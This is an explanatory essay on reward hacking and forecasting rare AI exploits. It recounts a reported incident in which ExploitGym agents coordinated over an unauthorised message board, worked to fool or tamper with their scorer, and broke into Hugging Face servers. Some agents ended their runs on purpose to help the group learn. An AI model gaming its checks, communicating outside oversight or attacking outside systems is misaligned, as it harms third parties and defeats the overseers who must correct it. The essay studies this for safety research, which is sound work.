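Suppose 1,200 agents attempt the six-hurdle break-in, and each attempt at a hurdle has a one in a thousand chance of success. If an agent that clears a hurdle can pass on what it found, all 1,200 can work on the same hurdle at once. The chance that at least one clears it in a given round is about 70 per cent, so all six hurdles take about nine rounds on average. A lone agent that could save its progress would need about 6,000 attempts, one after another.

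The calculation assumes that a discovery by one agent works for the others and that they trust it. The agents don't need to be running at the same time. Osogami points out that one agent may store a result that another later retrieves without knowing its source. He also notes that running more copies of an agent raises the chance that one will exploit a loophole. His proposal would count the actions of cooperating agents together, but he has no solution for agents that start cooperating by chance.

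### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be working separately began cooperating and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must exploit a weakness in software and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It had intended to keep the agents off the internet.

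METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures are approximate because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, did not have records of all the activity and relied on often unreliable AI agents to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts.

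A reward for honest work can keep a learner away from an exploit, but many of the agents could not earn one. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible by mistake. According to OpenAI, 93 per cent of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents developed a general way of cheating on the tasks in less than four hours. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained an answer and to fail them for cheating. They therefore worked hard to fool the scorer or tamper with it, and this work led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that the main motive was to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

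OpenAI calls the agents' attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. But it also says that in many cases, agents were still working on the attack days after they had found the correct answer because of their reasoning about the scorer. Greenblatt reports that the reason agents gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn about the scorer, while others wanted solutions to particular tasks or login details to share. In both accounts, the agents attacked an outside company to get a passing score.

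The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score. No agent had ever been rewarded for this particular break-in. They planned it because they predicted that it would help. A learner that plans this way can pursue a harmful strategy even if the strategy earns nothing until it is complete.

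Training may still have prepared them for it. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents also became more common during training. If these habits carried over to the test, the model had learned parts of a long strategy from shorter cheats that training rewarded.

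OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained login credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. This was serious harm to outsiders, though far below the thresholds for catastrophe. A flawed scoring incentive can therefore lead to more than harmless cheating.

Sharing seems to have been essential, since METR found that the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone. Each agent learned little about the scorer before its run ended. Some therefore took part in experiments that risked failing their own tasks, or deliberately ended their runs, so that the others could learn from the result. A lone agent would have gained nothing from this, but a group can learn from one agent's failed run and try again, even on a live system that can't be reset.

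The case also shows how easily people can fail to notice and stop harmful behavior. An OpenAI team saw signs of the message board in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI took the affected system offline on 5 July after an outage, then resumed testing two days later. It connected the agents to the attack only on 20 July, a week after the intrusion. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

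The agents in this case were highly capable and pretrained, and their assigned task was to exploit software. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that METR describes as highly persistent. Greenblatt attributes only about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI had tested alongside it. An untrained network with the same tools and flawed incentive would have produced meaningless text, so the case is no evidence about learners that start from nothing.

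It is also limited evidence about agents in ordinary use. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and supporting software from ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. In the original test, some agents read the message board, described the attack as unethical and refused to join.

For a group that shares its discoveries, however, a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. The test launched tens of thousands of agents, and one of them set up the main message board. If one agent in a thousand would start such a board, about 20 out of 20,000 would do so. After a hundredfold reduction, there would still be about an 18 per cent chance that at least one would, and the others would only have to find the board.

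## Can the end of the protection be predicted?

When a learner can find an exploit only by chance, the protection fails if three conditions hold. First, the number of trials $N$ times the exploit's probability per trial $p$ must reach about one, so that the learner is likely to find the exploit. Second, the exploit must score higher than honest work. Third, training must then last long enough for the learner to go from using the exploit rarely to using it regularly.

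Developers choose the number of trials, $N$, so they know it beforehand. In a run of 5.3 million trials, as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, an exploit should appear about once if its chance per trial, $p$, is 1 in 5.3 million. Forming a habit takes more than one success. At its starting rate, the Qwen model that replaced its test function would have tried the hack only about 18 times in the trials it took for hacks to outnumber correct solutions.

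Some harms need only the first condition. For example, a break-in damages its victim the first time it succeeds, whether or not training reinforces it. A learner that plans can also avoid the wait, because its $p$ may jump from almost zero to almost one when it learns how the scoring works. Prediction is difficult in every case because nobody knows $p$ in advance.

### A theorem about capable agents

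Marklund and colleagues prove a theorem about where to expect harm. Their agent knows exactly how the environment responds to every policy, and it picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward $\hat{r}$. The theorem concerns how much information the proxy carries about the designer's true reward $r^*$, measured in bits by the mutual information $I(r^*;\hat{r})$. If a designer conveys what they want in a message of $k$ bits, the proxy can carry at most $k$ bits about it.

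The paper compares the agent with two baselines. The contemporary value $V_0$ is the expected true reward of the best policy someone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or what the designer wants. In the electricity grid example, this is the value of the grid when its human managers run it and the coding agent does nothing. The primordial value $\overline{V}$ is the expected true reward when a perfect optimiser pursues a reward function that contains no information about what the designer wants. The paper assumes that $\overline{V}$ is close to zero and $V_0$ is far above it, because most ways of rearranging the world would be terrible for people.

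Performance is catastrophic if the expected true reward falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between $\overline{V} + \overline{\sigma}/2$ and $V_0$. Here $\overline{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. Because the threshold can't be higher than $V_0$, the best uninformed policy is safe by definition. The assumption that ignorant behaviour leaves the world in a good state needs defending. Whether it holds again depends on how much damage a single action can do.

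The theorem says that an agent can stay above the threshold only if

$$I(r^*;\hat{r}) \ge \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\overline{V}+\overline{\sigma}/2)\right)$$

The right-hand side has two factors:

- **Attainability.** $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about outcome $o$ if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the most attainable outcome. If even that one has a chance of only one in a million, the designer needs to identify about a million safe outcomes for the agent to find one it can reach.
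- **Divergence.** $d_{\text{KL}}$ measures how different two biased coins are, one landing heads with probability $V^\dagger$ and the other with probability $\overline{V}+\overline{\sigma}/2$. When the latter is a tiny number $\epsilon$, the divergence is roughly $V^\dagger \log_2(1/\epsilon)$ bits. It grows with the number of bits needed to single out one safe outcome.

If $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and the best attainability is one in a billion, the divergence is about 4 bits, so the proxy must contain at least 4 billion bits of information about the true reward, or about 500 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. An outcome for their coding agent is a record of everything it will observe, which might take terabytes to specify, and the designer might need millions or billions of these records. But for the divergence alone to reach a terabyte at $V^\dagger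 = 0.5$, $\epsilon$ would have to be about $2^{-16\text{ trillion}}$. Whether a safe reward is impossibly long therefore depends on how rare good outcomes are, which nobody has measured.

### Three assumptions

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad would reveal nothing about whether any other blackout is bad. The paper relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes with the same reward into cells, and proves the same bound with the attainability of cells in place of the attainability of outcomes. It argues that this helps little in a deterministic environment if the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable.

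The paper acknowledges that this case is extreme. Suppose instead that a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent then has a 63 per cent chance of being able to reach at least one of them, and the attainability factor falls from a million to about 1.6. A designer who can describe broad categories of acceptable outcomes may therefore need far fewer bits than one who has to list each outcome.

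A second assumption is that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about the environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest dropping this assumption in practice. The designer could correct the reward while watching the agent, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, so information about the reward would arrive over time instead of all at once. This works best for mistakes that are visible and reversible, so it would help more with a doctored test suite than with a blackout.

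The third assumption, exact optimisation, matters most for early learners. The agent never runs a trial, overlooks a strategy or uses up a budget. The theorem doesn't account for the effort of search, so it can't be used to predict how many trials bring a learner from harmless to catastrophic. The paper also notes that developers usually stop training early and freeze the network, and it leaves open when such a system is safe.

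### Goldilocks' Law

The paper does have a result about limited agents, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. It considers an agent that chooses its probabilities $P$ over policies to maximise

$$\lambda \times (\text{expected proxy reward}) - d_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

where $P_0$ is an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. The number $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. At zero, the agent behaves as if it were uninformed, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches the exact optimiser. This is the same trade-off as the penalty for drifting from a base model, with $\lambda$ equal to $1/\beta$.

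By the law, however few bits the designer can convey, there is a proxy of that size and a positive $\lambda$ at which the agent does better than $V_0$. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. Together with the first theorem, this means that a suitably limited agent can beat both a useless one and an extremely capable one.

The law establishes only that some such proxy exists, which doesn't mean a developer's own proxy is one. The proof uses a weak copy of the true reward plus random noise. The noise doesn't favour any particular kind of mistake, so a little pressure towards this proxy helps on average. But a test count that ranks doctored scripts above honest repairs is consistently wrong in one direction, so even slight pressure towards it could make the agent worse.

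Nor does the law say which $\lambda$ is too large. One can estimate this for a single exploit. If the exploit has starting probability $p_0$ and scores $D$ more than everything else, the formula makes it as likely as all other behaviour combined at about

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln(1/p_0)}{D}$$

With $D = 1$, that is about 14 for an exploit that starts at one in a million and 58 for one that starts at $10^{-25}$. So to locate the threshold, the developer needs to know the starting probability, which is what they were trying to find out.

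### Estimating the chance of a rare exploit

Sampling a model directly works only for exploits common enough to appear in the sample. EleutherAI tried to do better with importance sampling, which makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B to imitate some types of exploit and tracked how often it used other types as training went on. Each problem included a hint about its loophole. The method had four steps:

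1. Fine-tune a second copy of the model, the donor, on exploits without any written reasoning.
2. Let the donor write out its reasoning on the same problems. This reasoning often leans towards an exploit.
3. Give the opening words of that reasoning to the original model, let it continue and check whether it exploits the problem.
4. Multiply each success by the probability of those opening words under the original model, divided by their probability under the donor.

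If the donor writes a certain opening once in ten attempts and the original model writes it once in a million, an exploit that follows that opening counts as $10^{-5}$ of an exploit. The average of these weighted counts over all attempts estimates how often the original model would exploit the problem unprompted.

The early estimates were far too low. At the first checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training), the method put the exploit rate at 3 in a billion, but direct sampling found about 3 in 10,000. The direct figure is rough because it comes from two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. In a run of 5.3 million trials, the first rate would mean almost no exploits and the second about 1,500. The estimates came close to the measured rates only after exploits were common enough to count directly, and by then some estimates exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability.

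The method missed most early exploits because they didn't look deliberate. At one early checkpoint, 35 of 56 exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass", compared with only 32 of 192 at a later checkpoint. The donor's openings led the model towards deliberate cheating, but its early exploits were mostly bad code that happened to pass.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which types of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10 per cent. Every type that exceeded that rate had a steeper slope than every type that did not. When Claude, rather than a donor, wrote the openings, the predictions were about as good as chance.

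However, this was an easy test. Eight of the ten cases in which no exploit emerged came from models that hadn't been trained on exploits, so the method mainly had to distinguish those models from the one that had. EleutherAI also trained the models by imitation instead of reward. The experiment didn't test whether the method can predict which exploits emerge within a single run of reinforcement learning, which is what a developer would need.

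### Forecasting from the worst cases

Another approach tries to forecast what a finished model will do when far more people use it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that some requests are much more likely than others to produce a bad response. They call the chance that a given request produces one its elicitation probability. A tester who measures these probabilities learns even from requests that never produced a bad response in a test.

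The method measures how much worse the riskiest request gets as the number of requests grows. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one request in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$, $-\log Q(n)$ tends to follow a power law in $n$. Suppose the riskiest request in a hundred has a probability of $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest in a thousand has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, and if it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 100,000 requests will have a probability of about 1.7 per cent. The researchers fit the trend to the ten highest scores in the test set.

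In their experiments on misuse, they generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of several dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts of the worst of up to 90,000 requests, made from samples of 100 to 1,000, were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a developer think a model is safer than it is.

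Jones and colleagues hold the model fixed and increase the number of requests, so their method suits a million deployed copies of a software agent better than an agent in training, where every update can change $p$. The method also assumes that test requests resemble real ones. That assumption fails if a developer tests the agent on small programs and then gives it access to customers' networks. Most of the experiments also tracked the probability of words or responses chosen in advance, but a developer may not know what a new exploit will look like.

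### Task length as a gauge

If harmful strategies are long, the length of the tasks a system can complete might show how close it is to carrying them out. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 per cent reliability. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data file in October 2026 gave about 4.9 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

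These figures measure whether a model can finish a task someone gives it. The probability $p$ also depends on whether the model would start the task. If an agent starts a break-in once in 10,000 trials and finishes half of those it starts, $p$ is 1 in 20,000. Doubling its time horizon could at most double $p$, while a prompt that makes it ten times as likely to start would multiply $p$ by ten.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. A program scores them, and the agent does not have to deal with other agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reports that agents struggled more when feedback was unclear or they had to look for relevant information themselves. An agent breaking into a live server would often face both difficulties.

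Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for other lengths. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has got. If its 50 per cent horizon is $h$, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is $2^{-t/h}$. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. With $N$ independent tries, the longest task that the agent can expect to complete once has length

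$$t = h \log_2 N$$

This is the formula for search reach with a branching factor of 2, where each step is a piece of work of length $h$. With $h$ at 4 hours 49 minutes, a thousand tries would reach a task of about 48 hours, and a million would reach one of about 96 hours. Doubling the number of tries adds only one $h$ to the reach, but doubling $h$ doubles it.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the rule predicts an 80 per cent horizon of about 93 minutes, which is $\log_2(1/0.8) \approx 0.32$ times the 50 per cent horizon, but METR estimated 27 minutes. The model failed short tasks more often than a constant failure rate implies, so its success rate falls more gradually with task length. If the same pattern continues past the 50 per cent point, the model would complete long tasks more often than the rule predicts.

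How much more depends on the curve. The following estimates of what a thousand tries can reach use the constant rate and two standard curves that pass through METR's two figures. A Weibull curve lets the failure rate rise or fall steadily during a task, and the log-logistic curve is the one METR fits.

| Curve | Longest task that 1,000 tries can expect to complete once |
|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 48 hours |
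| Weibull | 590 hours |
| Log-logistic | 650,000 hours |

The last figure is 74 years of continuous work. We learn nothing useful about Claude from it, but it shows that two measurements of tasks lasting hours aren't enough to establish what happens on much longer ones.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a Weibull analysis of METR's data had persuaded him that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Opus 4.5 puzzled him because its estimated curve had much the same shape as other models' curves, despite the large gap between its two horizons. He suspected that the data for any one model were too noisy.

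A failure rate that fell during a task would be worrying, because an agent that had got through the first hours of a break-in would be increasingly likely to finish. But the rate can also appear to fall when easy and hard tasks are mixed. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but the agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the rest. Its overall 50 per cent horizon is 2.6 hours. From that horizon, the constant-rate rule predicts success on only 0.5 per cent of 20-hour tasks, but the agent completes 12.5 per cent of them. Nearly all of those successes are on the easier tasks, because a 20-hour task takes the agent about four tries if it is one of the easier ones and about a million if it is one of the harder ones.

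*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's usual curves can't distinguish these explanations. Repeated runs can help, because if tasks differ a lot in difficulty, two runs of the same task will tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao analyzed METR's repeated runs and found no clear evidence that any model's failure rate falls during a task. In the older data, the results suggested that the rate rises for five leading models, but only under assumptions that can't be tested with the data. In the newer data, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or only estimated how long they would take.

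If Zhao is right, retrying a single hard strategy helps an agent less than the average curve suggests. That adds little protection if there are many harmful strategies, since the agent needs only one that is unusually easy for its length.

### Counting steps before the first success

A test that records partial progress can show improvement before an agent completes a full task. The UK AI Security Institute has a simulated network, called a cyber range, in which a full attack takes 32 steps. The following table roughly illustrates how such a test would behave, assuming that every step is equally hard and that a run ends at the first failure.

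| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.0 | 1 in 4.3 billion |
| 80 per cent | 4.0 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 90 per cent | 8.7 | 3.4 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 15.3 | 19 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 27.2 | 72 per cent |

In ten runs, a tester would probably see no complete attack from an agent that completes 80 per cent of steps or from one that completes 50 per cent, but the first agent would complete four times as many steps on average. The reward in such a range can be sparse for the agent even though the tester sees every step.

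### Do small hacks warn of large ones?

Small hacks would give good warning of longer ones if nothing changed except the number of trials. Suppose a four-action exploit first appears after 10,000 trials, which suggests a branching factor of about 10. An eight-action exploit should then take about 100 million trials. If the number of trials grew fivefold a year, the developers would have more than five years to prepare. But if the next base model had a branching factor of 2, the longer exploit would take only 256 trials. The forecast holds only as long as the developers keep the same model, prompts and tools.

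Small hacks are also so common that seeing one is only weak evidence that serious harm will follow. Suppose that 1 per cent of projects end in serious harm, that all of these show small hacks first, and that 95 per cent of all projects show them. A developer who sees a small hack should raise the estimated risk from 1 per cent to only 1.05 per cent. The developer would learn more from finding no hacks after a thorough search, or from seeing the kind of hack change, for example if an agent that used to edit test scripts started to probe other machines.

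There may be little time to react. Pan and colleagues found abrupt shifts as capability grew. In the simple model of the training plateau, an exploit that starts at one attempt in 10,000 has reached only one in 1,000 when a tenth of the wait remains. At that rate, someone would have to check about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the exploit at least once. EleutherAI's results suggest that looking for suspicious reasoning would miss many of the first cases.

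The Hugging Face intrusion had smaller precursors, from the searches for hidden files during training to the early signs of the message board. This supports the idea that small hacks come before large ones, but it gives less support to the strong version of the argument for harmlessness, which also depends on developers recognising a warning and acting on it.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

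Regulators can't wait for a reliable estimate of $p$, so some rules use the amount of training computation instead. As Osogami explains, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic calculations on numbers). Its provider then has extra obligations, such as supplying technical documentation. Other researchers have recommended a threshold of $10^{26}$.

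Training compute predicts the abilities of most language models fairly well, because they share the same basic architecture and differ mainly in size and amount of training data. A common estimate of compute multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations. A developer can calculate this before training begins, whereas sampling exploits requires an existing model.

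But models far below the threshold can also learn to exploit their rewards. By the same estimate, a model with 4 billion parameters would need more than 400 trillion tokens to reach $10^{25}$ operations, yet Qwen 3 4B learned to hack its tests on most problems. The reinforcement learning can take very little computation. Deng and colleagues' average run with a model of that size took about 49 hours on a graphics processor. Even at $10^{15}$ operations a second, this is less than a fifty-thousandth of the threshold. These hacks only spoiled a task, so the threshold may still be a reasonable guide to which models could do more serious damage.

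Osogami's main objection is that training compute doesn't capture what a model gains by reasoning when it runs. A developer can let a model reason for longer, or make more attempts, without adding to its training compute. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an idea of how large the gain can be. Without writing out any reasoning, leading models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50 per cent time horizon of only about three minutes. METR's horizons for leading models, which use written reasoning and tools, are measured in hours. The tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

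A second threshold for compute at run time would be harder to enforce. Osogami points out that researchers understand much less about how performance grows with this kind of compute, and that the growth depends on the task, the model and the search method. Some models are also built to reason with less compute, so the same number of operations can produce very different abilities. Training and use are also hard to separate when an agent trains on the results of its own searches. A regulator would have to decide whether the search that found a way to break in counts towards the training of the next version.
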